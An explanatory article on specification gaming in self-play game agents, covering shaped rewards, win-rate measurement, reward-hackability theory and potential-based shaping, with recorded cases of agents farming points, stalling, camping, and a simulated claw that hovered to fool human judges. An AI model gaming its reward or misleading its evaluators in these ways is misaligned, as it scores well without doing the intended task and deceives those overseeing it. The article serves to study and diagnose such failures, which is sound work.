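# Specification gaming in self-play game agents: when the reward rises and the win rate falls

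## Self-play training, shaped rewards and the two curves

Reinforcement learning is a trial-and-error method in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour toward actions that led to higher rewards. Games suit this method because a program can play against copies of itself as often as the hardware allows. Designers often reward intermediate achievements as well as wins, and the total reward can then rise during training while the program wins fewer games against outside opponents. A badly chosen reward, a breakdown in training or a misleading measurement can each produce this pattern, and each needs a different fix.

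### One agent and one game

*Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) describes a two-player game small enough to illustrate all the terms used here. The players, Pink and Green, move at the same time on a 10 by 10 grid. On each step, a player either moves one square and paints the tile it lands on, or stays put and locks its tile so the opponent can never repaint it. After 250 steps, the player with more tiles wins.

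The agent is the program that learns. The state is its situation at a given step, represented here by 206 numbers covering both players' positions, the owner of every tile, the locks and the steps left. An action is one of the agent's five options (four moves and a lock). A policy is the rule that turns a state into a probability for each action. Singh's policy is a neural network, and training changes its weights using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). This standard algorithm makes actions more likely when they turned out better than expected, using small, capped updates.

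The agent receives a numerical reward after each step, and the return is the sum of these rewards over one game. Training usually maximises a discounted return, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k. Singh sets γ to 0.99. A checkpoint is a copy of the agent saved during training. A researcher who saves one every 1,000 games can compare the agent at game 8,000 with the agent at game 12,000.

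### Why agents train against themselves

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The obvious alternative is a fixed opponent, and a fixed opponent soon stops being useful. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain this with the Elo model, the basis of chess ratings, in which the chance that player v beats player w depends only on the gap between their ratings f:

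P(v beats w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w)))), with α > 0

Once v is far stronger than w, this curve is almost flat. A small improvement in v makes no visible difference to its results, so the learning algorithm has almost no gradient to follow. The curve is just as flat when v is far weaker, so a beginner who loses every game to an expert gets the same −1 whatever they try. The curve is steepest where the ratings are equal. An agent that plays a copy of itself stays near that point because the copy improves as the agent does.

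AlphaZero (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017) started from random network weights and trained for 700,000 steps on games against itself. Self-play also saves designers some work. Cohen (2020) writes in *Training intelligent adversaries using self-play with ML-Agents* that before Unity added self-play to its training toolkit, training its tennis and soccer agents reliably took significant reward engineering.

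Singh's setup is similar, but Pink and Green are separate networks with identical settings that learn simultaneously, so each plays against the other rather than a copy of itself. Singh also calls this self-play, which is common usage, though the difference matters when interpreting the win rate.

### Why designers pay for more than the win

The natural reward for a game is the terminal reward, which is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the game ends. Early in training, an agent learns very little from it, because the policy is close to random and each sequence of 250 actions produces a single number. The algorithm has to average over many games to find out which actions helped. Discounting further weakens the signal for opening moves. Singh calculates that, with a discount factor of 0.99, the result is worth only 0.99^249, or about 8 percent, of its value at the first step.

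In some games, beginners rarely win or lose. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) uses the "opposition game", a simple exercise in chess endgame strategy, and declares a draw after a set number of moves, partly because a weak player may not find the win even from a winning position. An agent that draws nearly all its games receives nearly the same reward whatever it does, so the reward gives it little basis for choosing one action over another.

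So designers add payments for events along the way: a captured piece in chess, damage in a fighting game, territory in a game like Singh's. The result is a shaped reward. In its corrected version Singh's agent receives, at each step,

At each step, the agent's reward is 0.1 × (net change in its tiles) + 0.5 × (new locks). On the last step, the agent also receives 1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

The agent now receives feedback within a step of the action that earned it. But the formula also fixes how much winning counts relative to locks and tiles. Winning instead of losing is worth 2 points, the same as four locks or twenty tiles. Singh reports returns of roughly 5 to 30 points in magnitude, so the result of the game makes up a modest part of the agent's return.

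Rewarding tiles may be harmless in this game, since more tiles means a win, but it can still do harm. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) cites a racing boat that circled to hit the same bonus targets repeatedly. It also notes that shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, meaning that it rewards only the change in a score attached to each state. Unity's *Training Self Play* guide recommends restraint in shaping because learning in adversarial games is already unstable.

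### The return curve and the win-rate curve

Anyone who trains such an agent can plot two curves. The first is the average return per game during training. It requires no extra work, because training already produces the rewards, but it is hard to interpret when there is an opponent. Unity's *ELO Rating System* page warns that cumulative reward may not be a meaningful measure of progress in adversarial games, because the same agent collects more reward against a worse opponent than against a better one.

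If the reward in self-play were only ±1 for the result, the two players' returns would sum to zero in every game, and the average over both seats would stay at zero throughout training. Any rise in that average must therefore come from the shaped rewards. Suppose that at one checkpoint of an agent like Singh's, each side finishes with 30 tiles and 10 locks, for an average return of 3 + 5 = 8. If each side finishes with 25 tiles and 20 locks at a later checkpoint, the average is 2.5 + 10 = 12.5. The curve has risen by more than half, but this doesn't show whether the later agent would beat the earlier one.

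The other curve answers that kind of question. The researcher freezes each checkpoint, plays it against a chosen opponent, and counts. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) gives the formula, with draws counted as half:

win rate = (wins + ½ × draws) / (wins + losses + draws)

The players also swap seats and play an equal number of games in each, to offset any advantage of moving first. The number of games determines how precise the measured win rate is. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of simulated badminton, uses 200 rallies for each pairing and puts the 95 percent interval near an even score at about ±7 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.25/200)). At that sample size, a five-point drop between two checkpoints is weak evidence of a real change.

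The choice of opponent matters at least as much. *BRExIt* (2022), a study of opponent modelling, compared three versions of one self-play agent, saved after 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 games. The 200,000-game version was the weakest in direct matches, but it was the strongest against Monte Carlo tree search, a method that chooses moves by simulating many continuations. Its equivalent strength there was 95, compared with 79 for each of the others. A report that the win rate fell is therefore incomplete unless it names the opponent. The safest choice is a reference opponent, a fixed player that the agent never trains against. Researchers can also play saved checkpoints against one another (cross-play).

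### Why a mirror match always gives 50 percent

Training games have winners too, so it is tempting to take the win rate from them and save the trouble of separate tests. For an agent that plays its own current version this number is worthless as a measure of strength. Call a game in which the same version occupies both seats a mirror match, and write w(a, b) for the win rate of a against b, with draws as half and seats alternating. Every game hands out exactly one point between the two players, so

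w(a, b) + w(b, a) = 1.

When agent a plays a copy of itself, the two win rates are equal and sum to 1, so w(a, a) = ½. Balduzzi and colleagues define a game with the same symmetry. In their definition, the probability of winning minus one half changes sign when the players swap, so it must be zero when both players are the same agent.

An agent's win rate against itself does not depend on its skill. A world-class agent and one that moves at random both score 50 percent against themselves. An agent that forgets everything between two checkpoints scores 50 percent at both. If the training log counts wins only for the player who moves first, the win rate may be 55 or 60 percent, but the excess over 50 comes from the advantage of moving first rather than the agent's strength.

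In Singh's run, the agent's win rate against a player choosing actions uniformly at random fell from 73.5 percent at game 8,000 to 21.6 percent at game 12,000. Over the same stretch, Pink's win rate against Green, taken over the latest hundred games, stayed near 50 percent. It could have moved, because Pink and Green are separate networks, but Singh's explanation is that both adapted to each other at the same pace. In another run, without rescaled inputs, Pink's training win rate reached 97 to 100 percent by game 8,400, yet at game 12,000 the agent won only 12.6 percent of its games against the random player. So even with separate networks, a rising training win rate doesn't prove that the agent is getting stronger.

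A collapse becomes visible when the agent plays an outside opponent or an older checkpoint. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had such a check built into training: a new version had to score 55 percent against the best earlier one before it could generate training games. AlphaZero dropped this step. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a version that beats its immediate predecessor may still lose to older ones, so passing such a check doesn't guarantee that the new version is stronger overall.

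The share of draws in a mirror match can offer a clue that an agent's play has changed. A hundred games with 48 wins, 48 losses and 4 draws give a win rate of 50 percent, and so do a hundred games with 5 wins, 5 losses and 90 draws. If an agent that used to finish its games now moves aimlessly until the move limit, only the share of decisive games will show the change. This check doesn't work for every game. Singh's game, for example, always stops at step 250 and ends in a draw less than 2 percent of the time.

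### Three explanations

Specification gaming means scoring well on an objective as written without doing what its designer intended. The usual source for the term is Krakovna (2018), who used it in the list *Specification gaming examples in AI* to mean clear hacks rather than merely suboptimal solutions. Many writers say "reward hacking" instead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, define that phrase formally: optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. For game agents, the stand-in is the shaped reward and the true reward is winning. "Reward hacking" has since also come to mean cheating by language models on tasks described in words, and *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues for keeping the two senses separate. Only the older sense applies to an agent that learns a board game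 from rewards alone.

Krakovna and colleagues blame such behaviour on a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm", which is the most important distinction for diagnosis. A specification error means that the policy that earns the most reward is not the one that wins the most. In an optimisation failure, the objective favours good play, but training doesn't produce it, or produces it and then loses it. One way to tell them apart is to imagine a perfect learner, which would win with a sound objective but still play badly with a faulty one. It might even play worse than a weaker learner, since a strong algorithm can find loopholes that a weaker one misses.

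In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) similarly distinguished specification problems from robustness problems, using a performance score that was separate from the agent's reward and hidden from the agent. The win rate against a reference opponent can serve the same purpose here. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that an agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal even when the objective is correct.

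When the return rises and the win rate falls, there are three explanations to consider:

1. The reward is wrong: the agent has become better at collecting payments, and the play that collects the most is not the play that wins the most.
2. The training is failing: the reward favours good play, but the agent never learns it or loses it, for instance through co-adaptation, in which two agents that train together specialise against each other and play worse against anyone else.
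3. One of the measurements misleads: the return has risen only because the training opponents changed, say, or the win rate has dropped because of too few games or an odd choice of opponent.

A fault in the reward, the training or the code that decides who won can each produce a rising reward and a falling win rate, so the two curves alone don't show which is responsible. More than one can also be present at once. Singh's first version, which won 26.8 percent of its games against the random player after 84,000 games of training, had all three. Its reward gave points for every existing lock again on every step, so that five locks at step 50 brought in 50 extra points, while winning brought in none. Its training fed the network badly scaled inputs. And the code that decided who had won compared the players' total rewards instead of counting their tiles.

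## First explanation: the reward pays for something other than winning

Singh's first reward gave nothing for winning, which made the fault easy to spot. A reward that includes winning can fail in the same way if its other terms are large enough. The agent then gets more total reward from play that wins less often, and a learning algorithm that works perfectly will move toward that play.

### A finisher and a farmer

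Take a board game in which captured pieces return to the board after a while. The reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0.1 for each capture. There are no draws, and for now the return is a plain sum without discounting. Two policies play the same reference opponent. The finisher makes 4 captures per game and wins 80 percent of its games. The farmer takes the same pieces again each time they come back, so it makes 40 captures per game but wins only 10 percent. Their average returns are

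finisher: 4 × 0.1 + (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0

farmer: 40 × 0.1 + (0.1 − 0.9) = 4.0 − 0.8 = 3.2

The farmer loses nine games in ten and earns more than three times as much. To find where the balance tips, write w for the payment per capture. The finisher earns 4w + 0.6 and the farmer earns 40w − 0.8, so farming pays more when

36w > 1.4, or w > 0.039 approximately.

A reward of 0.1 per capture is more than twice the safe amount, even though it is small next to the reward for a win. The risk depends on how many captures a game can hold, and that number has no natural limit when captured pieces return to the board. If each side had 12 pieces and captured pieces stayed off the board, a player who took all 12 but won only 10 percent of its games would average 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, less than the finisher.

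Discounting lowers the threshold, because the result comes last and is discounted the most. Suppose both policies play games of 250 steps with their captures spread evenly, and γ is 0.99, as in Singh's setup. Seen from the first step, the result keeps about 8 percent of its value and the average capture keeps about 37 percent. Farming then earns more reward for any w above roughly 0.009.

Winning also ends the game, so the agent stops earning rewards for captures. Suppose the agent has a winning move available, which would earn it +1. If it delays for k more captures and then wins with probability q, it earns 0.1k + (2q − 1) on average. Delaying is better whenever k > 20(1 − q). An agent that would still win half the time needs 11 more captures to gain from delaying, and one that is certain to win later needs only one.

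The best policy might farm first and win afterwards. A policy that made 40 captures and won 90 percent of its games would earn 4.0 + 0.8 = 4.8, more than either the finisher or the farmer. If the game allows such play, the reward favours a strong player, and an agent stuck at a 10 percent win rate has a training problem. The case for a specification error therefore depends on whether farming lowers the win rate. That is plausible when the opponent can build an attack while the agent is recapturing.

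The example also reproduces the two curves. Suppose training starts with a beginner that makes one capture per game and wins 5 percent of the time, for a return of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. As it turns into the finisher, its return climbs to 1.0 and its win rate to 80 percent. If it then farms in a growing fraction λ of its games, its return is 1.0 + 2.2λ and its win rate is 80 − 70λ percent. Every increase in λ raises the return, which is all the algorithm optimizes. Skalse and colleagues describe the same general pattern, in which the true reward rises and then drops while the stand-in reward keeps climbing, and they cite plots by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) and Pan and colleagues (2022) in which the drop is sudden. So the reward can be flawed even if both curves rise early in training. Beginners who learn to capture also win more, which is probably why the designer rewarded captures.

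### When two checkpoints are an instance of hackability

Skalse and colleagues' formal definition makes it possible to say exactly what the two curves establish. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two different reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

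π′ scores higher than π on the first reward but lower on the second. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, meaning that raising one can never lower the other.

For a game agent, J₁ is the shaped return and J₂ is the average of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. With draws counted as half a win, J₂ equals twice the win rate minus 1, so J₂ and the win rate rank policies in the same order. If π is an early checkpoint that plays like the finisher and π′ is a later one that plays like the farmer, J₁ rises from 1.0 to 3.2 and J₂ falls from 0.6 to −0.8, so both conditions hold. Any two checkpoints meet the definition if the later one has a higher expected return and a lower win rate.

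This works only if both numbers come from games against the same opponents. The definition compares two policies in one environment, and the opponent is part of the agent's environment. Skalse and colleagues use the standard single-agent model, a Markov decision process. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an agent in a multi-player game faces such a process when the other players are fixed, but not when they are learning too.

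Suppose the finisher keeps the same policy but meets a careless training partner, from whom it takes 25 pieces instead of 4. If its win rate stays the same, its return rises from 1.0 to 3.1. A researcher who took the return from the training log and the win rate from separate tests could mistake this for a change in the agent. Measuring both in the same games against the reference opponent avoids this mistake.

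### The objection that almost every reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues prove that hackability is very hard to avoid. If the set of policies includes every way an agent might randomise its moves, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

The reason is easiest to see when a player can choose its policy for each game by flipping a weighted coin. Suppose the shaped reward and the win rate never rank two policies in opposite orders. Then some policy A is best on both scores and some policy Z is worst on both. A player who uses A with probability λ and Z otherwise can reach any level in between, and both scores rise steadily with λ. Suppose a third policy wins as often as the mixture with λ = 0.5 but collects as much shaped reward as the mixture with λ = 0.7. The mixture with λ = 0.6 wins more than this policy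 but collects less shaped reward, so the two scores rank them in opposite orders. This can be avoided only if every policy matches the same mixture on both scores, in which case both scores rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that randomise move by move. It still holds for policies close to the best and for policies that are almost deterministic.

So even a tiny capture bonus is hackable. At w = 0.01, a policy with 4 captures and an 80 percent win rate earns 0.04 + 0.60 = 0.64. A policy with 10 captures and a 79 percent win rate earns 0.10 + 0.58 = 0.68, a higher reward for winning one fewer game in a hundred. The objection is that if nearly every shaped reward is hackable, calling a particular one hackable doesn't explain why an agent stopped winning.

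The objection is right about the label, but the theorem only shows that a badly ranked pair exists somewhere among all possible policies, including ones that no training run would ever visit. This run did visit the two saved checkpoints, in that order, and the measurements give the size of the loss. A fall from 80 to 10 percent is much more serious than a fall from 80 to 79. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and suggest counting a disagreement only when the loss in true reward exceeds some margin. They also prove that for any finite set of policies and any true reward, there is an unhackable stand-in that isn't equivalent to the true reward. At w = 0.01, for example, the finisher earns 0.64 and the farmer earns −0.4, so the reward ranks those two correctly.

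*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to what a designer worries about. It calls the earlier definition too restrictive and argues that hacking should mean falling below some threshold of true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states this formally. A stand-in that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the stand-in does worse on the true reward than the reference policy does. If the finisher is the reference policy, captures and wins correlate in its play, and only the example's two policies are allowed, then the reward is hackable when w exceeds 0.039 and safe below that, which matches the threshold calculated earlier. This definition is hard to use for diagnosis because it concerns the policy with the highest possible return, and nobody knows whether a given checkpoint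 is close to it.

Both definitions leave open what happens when good and bad play earn nearly the same reward. Osei (2026) built a single-agent example in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A simulated robot on a 5 by 5 grid can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and its sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-written policy that covered dirt scored 24.0 on the sensor and averaged 0 deliveries, while a policy that delivered it scored 23.9 and averaged 3.6. A network trained on the sensor reward scored 23 without delivering any dirt.

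The sensor reward was barely higher for covering dirt than for delivering it, but covering takes one action and delivery takes a long chain of them, so random exploration finds covering first. The same could happen to a game agent at w = 0.039, where the finisher and the farmer earn the same reward and the agent learns whichever style is easier. In such a case, both the reward and the training contribute to the failure. Osei also trained an agent with a penalty for covering or abandoning dirt. It delivered two of the four pieces of dirt, covered none, and got the same sensor score of 23. It also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of proper cleaning, so the improvement can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

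### Payments that leave the best policy unchanged

A designer can pay for intermediate events without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how for a single agent. Attach a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. For each move from state s to state s′, add the payment

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the learning algorithm uses. The potential can be any function of the state. Over a whole game of T steps, the discounted payments add up to

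[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum reduces to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero when the game ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on the starting position and not on the policy. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

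Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular game, as the capture reward of 0.01 shows for the finisher and the farmer, but the designer has to know something about the game to be sure.

In a small example from Klassen, a cyclist loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for each step forward. One step forward and one step back then earns −1 + 3 − 1 = +1, so riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 points for each step back, the same loop earns −2 and the cyclist has a reason to finish.

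The capture game has the same fault and the same repair. Let Φ be 0.1 times the number of opposing pieces currently off the board. Without discounting, the agent earns 0.1 when it captures a piece and pays 0.1 when the piece returns. When the game ends, it also pays 0.1 for every piece still off the board, because the potential must finish at zero. The capture payments now cancel in every game:

finisher: 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.6

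farmer: 4.0 − 4.0 − 0.8 = −0.8

The agent that finishes the game is ahead again by the full difference in results. Agents still get a reward as soon as they capture something, which can still speed up learning. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the previous best agent for that strategy game was trained with this form of reward, called potential-based shaping.

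The repair can fail if it ignores discounting or omits the final penalty. If γ is 0.99 and a piece returns ten steps after its capture, a flat penalty of 0.1 on its return is worth only about 0.090 at the time of capture, so the agent still gains almost 0.01 from each loop. The correct formula removes this gain by subtracting 0.001 per step for each piece that stays off the board. Without the final penalty, the agent keeps 0.1 for every piece that is off the board when the game ends, and that bonus can compete with the reward for the game's result. Under Singh's tile reward, painting a tile and losing it again earns nothing overall (apart from discounting), but the agent similarly keeps the reward for the tiles it holds at the end.

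The theorem also means that potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the designer's original reward even when that reward is wrong. Osei's agent received potential-based rewards for approaching dirt and the bin, but it still learned to hide the dirt because the original sensor reward counted hidden dirt as clean. In a game, potential-based shaping won't fix a fault in the code that decides the winner.

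### The theorem in games with several players

With more than one learner, there is usually no single best policy, since the best way to play depends on the opponent. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which no player can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the theorem to this setting. If every other player's policy is fixed, a player's shaped return differs from its original return by the constant −Φ(s₀), so its best replies are unchanged. This is true for every player, so the shaped game has exactly the same equilibria as the original. The result holds even if the players have different potentials or some have none.

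Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the converse for several players: for added rewards of any other form, there may be a game in which the equilibria change. *ARMS* (2026), a paper on automatic reward shaping, shows that in deterministic environments the equilibria also stay the same if the new reward ranks complete games in the same order as the old one. The unrepaired capture reward does not meet this condition, since a loss with 40 captures earns 4.0 − 1 = 3.0 and a win with 4 captures earns 1.4.

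Devlin and Kudenko tested their result on a small coordination game. Two agents with a shared payoff could take a safe route worth 9 or a risky one worth 10 if they then chose the same action and −10 if they didn't. Without shaping, the pairs learned to coordinate in 72 percent of cases. A helpful potential raised this to 100 percent. A potential that favoured the mismatch lowered it to zero, but those agents settled on the safe route, which is also an equilibrium of the original game. Devlin and Kudenko then gave other agents a flat 10 for entering the risky branch and 30 for reaching the mismatch. A mismatch now earned 10 + 30 − 10 = 30 and coordination earned 10 + 10 = 20, so these agents learned to mismatch. In the original payoff, they scored 20 points less per game than if they had coordinated.

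This game is cooperative, so the experiment is little evidence of how often competitive agents go wrong. It does show a weakness of the theorem, because shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach. That matters less when two players have opposite interests. Lu and colleagues note that in a two-player zero-sum matrix game (a single-round game in which one side's gain is the other's loss), every equilibrium has the same expected payoff.

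### What self-play adds

In a zero-sum game, each player's reward is the negative of the other's, so the average return over both players in a mirror match is always zero. This is true even when the reward includes more than ±1 for winning or losing. A rising average therefore shows that the reward isn't zero-sum.

A rising average also rules out correct potential-based shaping of a ±1 result. Such shaping shifts the average only by the potential of the starting position, which doesn't change during training. This holds only if the log discounts rewards with the same γ as the shaping formula. A log that adds up rewards without discounting includes the small per-step deductions, which can drift as the agent's play changes.

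In a mirror match with the unrepaired capture reward, the rewards for winning and losing cancel out, leaving only the rewards for captures. Two finishers receive 0.4 each, while two farmers receive 4.0 each. Both copies therefore gain by prolonging the game, and they don't need to coordinate because each copy's update follows its own return.

Each copy could still try to win, so farming might not last. Suppose a finisher beats a farmer 90 percent of the time and ends the game so early that the farmer makes only 10 captures. The finisher then earns 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and the farmer earns 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2.

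| The agent's policy | Return against a finisher | Return against a farmer | Win rate against a finisher | Win rate against a farmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finisher | 0.4 | 1.2 | 50% | 90% |
| Farmer | 0.2 | 4.0 | 10% | 50% |

Finishing earns slightly more reward than farming against a finisher but far less against a farmer, even though it would win nine games in ten there. If these were the only two policies, the shaped game would have two equilibria, one where both players finish and one where both farm. If the opponent farms in a fraction q of its games, farming earns more reward when 2.8q > 0.2(1 − q), or q > 1/15. Training against a fixed finisher would never reach that threshold. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the learner, so it farms more as the learner does, and a little accidental farming can lead both copies to farm.

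An equilibrium of the shaped game therefore guarantees nothing in the real game. In a symmetric game that rewards only the result, a policy in equilibrium with its own copy wins at least half its games on average against any opponent, because otherwise the copy would gain by switching to that opponent's policy. The farmers' equilibrium means only that no opponent can earn more shaped reward by switching, and an opponent who gives up that reward can win 90 percent of the games. With the repaired reward, farming itself earns nothing, and finishing is the better choice against either opponent.

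A designer might instead make captures zero-sum by subtracting 0.1 from a player's reward for each piece it loses. This removes the joint gain, since the capture rewards of two farmers now sum to zero, but captures can still outweigh wins against other opponents. If the farmer of the first example loses 10 pieces per game to the reference opponent, it earns 4.0 − 1.0 − 0.8 = 2.2. A finisher who loses 4 pieces earns 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.6. The average reward in mirror matches would stay at zero even though the reward still favoured the farmer, so a flat curve doesn't show that the reward favours winning.

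The zero-sum argument does not apply when the learner plays older copies of itself and the log records only the learner's return. If the learner's win rate against those copies rises from 50 to 70 percent, its average return rises from 0 to 0.4 on a pure win-or-loss reward. The older copies' average return falls by the same amount, but that loss is not logged. The researcher has to include the older copies' returns to use the argument here.

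## Recorded cases of agents scoring high and playing badly

Since the 1990s, researchers have seen real agents behave much like the invented farmer in the capture game. Few of them published a win rate alongside the reward, and hardly any of the agents trained by self-play. The cases still show which rewards agents have exploited, how they did it and what fixed the problem.

### Loops

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. Ng and colleagues recount in their paper on potential-based shaping that the agent at one point rode in circles near the start. It earned a reward for moving toward the goal and received no penalty for moving away, so it gained reward on part of every lap. Klassen's cyclist is a simplified version of this agent, and the same fix applies.

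Ng and colleagues also report a story that David Andre and Astro Teller told them privately about training a soccer robot. Because possession matters in soccer, Andre and Teller rewarded the robot for touching the ball. It stayed next to the ball and vibrated, touching it as often as possible.

The best-known case of an agent circling for points comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just after they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the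 track, its average score was 20 percent above that of human players and higher than a boat could earn by completing the course normally.

OpenAI had included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing agents, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. Such a benchmark ranks the circling boat above one that finishes every time. The score was both the reward and the measure of success, so someone had to watch the boat to discover the fault. OpenAI suggests several remedies, including imitating human players and occasional human feedback, but doesn't report trying any of them on this game.

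A similar loop appeared in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which a team of agents, each controlling one unit, fights small battles. The designers rewarded damage to the enemy's hit points or shields, but units of one race, the Protoss, regrow their shields over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna, Lu and colleagues (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026) that the agents passed up chances to kill Protoss units, let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

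Suppose an enemy has 100 hit points and 50 shield points, and each point of damage earns one point of reward. Killing it without pausing earns 150 points. Each pause that lets the shields regrow fully adds another 50, so three pauses double the reward. The designers patched the exploit. Samvelyan doesn't give a win rate, so it is unclear whether farming shields made the agents lose battles or only delayed their wins.

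### Stalling and camping

An agent can also protect its score by avoiding whatever would end the game. Tom Murphy's 2013 program for Nintendo games used recordings of a person playing to infer which numbers in the console's memory tended to go up, then searched for button presses that raised them. In Tetris it stacked the pieces badly, and just before the stack reached the top it paused the game and left it paused. Disabling the pause button would have prevented this without making the program better at Tetris.

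In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player wins, or "ascends", by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. Agents ascend so rarely that rewarding only ascension teaches them nothing, so researchers usually train them on the game score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. Dharna and colleagues report that in the NetHack Challenge, a competition held at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there over and over.

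Dharna and colleagues attribute the camping to the score, which they consider a poor substitute for progress. They may be right, but one would also expect a weak player to camp under a sound reward, because deeper levels are more dangerous and a dead character earns nothing more. A player good enough to ascend would kill many monsters and collect plenty of gold on the way, and might well outscore the campers. In that case the score would favour good play, and the agents' limited skill would be the main reason for camping. Deciding between these explanations requires comparing the campers' scores with the score of a player who can win.

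*Reward Shaping* (2026) describes a hobby project that is a rare case of stalling in which the win rate was logged. The developer trained an agent on single fights in Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the enemy attacks each time the player ends a turn. One version of the reward deducted points for lost health and added points for killing enemies. The agent became reluctant to end its turns and played useless cards to delay the next attack. Fights that take a reasonable player five or six turns ran past 40, and the agent often lost by attrition.

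Its win rate had still risen, from about 5 percent under an earlier reward to 40–50 percent. The win rate kept rising while the agent exploited the reward, so the developer noticed the problem from the length of the fights instead. The next version gave 1 to 2 points for a win, depending on remaining health, and −1 for a loss. It also subtracted 0.01 per turn and penalized damage. The win rate rose to 70–85 percent, and fights shortened to four to eight turns.

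The developer credits the turn penalty with removing the incentive to stall endlessly. But turn penalties total only 0.34 more in a 40-turn fight than in a six-turn fight, while winning instead of losing adds at least 2 to the reward. The reward for winning may have done more to discourage stalling, but the new version combined several changes, so their separate effects can't be determined from the results.

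### Learned rewards

Instead of writing a reward by hand, which may be faulty, designers can learn one from people. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent, asked which was better, and trained a network to predict the answers. The network's output then served as the agent's reward. In one test on the Atari game Pong, the researchers generated the judgements from the game's true score instead of asking people, and gathered them all at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long, repetitive rallies. Gathering judgements throughout training fixed this, because the judgements then covered the agent's new behaviour.

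The same team trained a simulated claw to grasp objects. The people judging it saw only one camera view, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. In Pong, they could check the learned reward against the game's own score, but they had no such check for the claw because the judges' impression was supposed to be the measure of success.

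To encourage exploration in the game Pokémon Red, Peter Whidden's program stored past screens and rewarded the agent whenever the current one differed enough from all of them. This got the agent out of the first room quickly. Once outdoors, it settled at a spot with animated water, flowers and wandering characters, because the movement there kept producing screens that counted as new. Whidden raised the threshold for novelty, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Because Whidden changed only one number in the reward, this is unusually good evidence of what caused the agent to stay in one place.

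### Several agents learning at once

Bowen Baker and colleagues (2020) used self-play to train teams for hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable walls, blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight, and the seekers for finding them. Early versions of the playground had no boundary, and the hiders learned to hold a wall between themselves and the seekers while running backward forever. The researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty for going far outside it.

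This case is the closest to a self-play game agent, but its reward and win rate would not have diverged. The hiders were rewarded for staying hidden, and they always won. They would probably also have had an excellent win rate against a fixed team of seekers. The researchers objected to the running because they wanted to see inventive use of the objects, which neither the reward nor the win rate measured.

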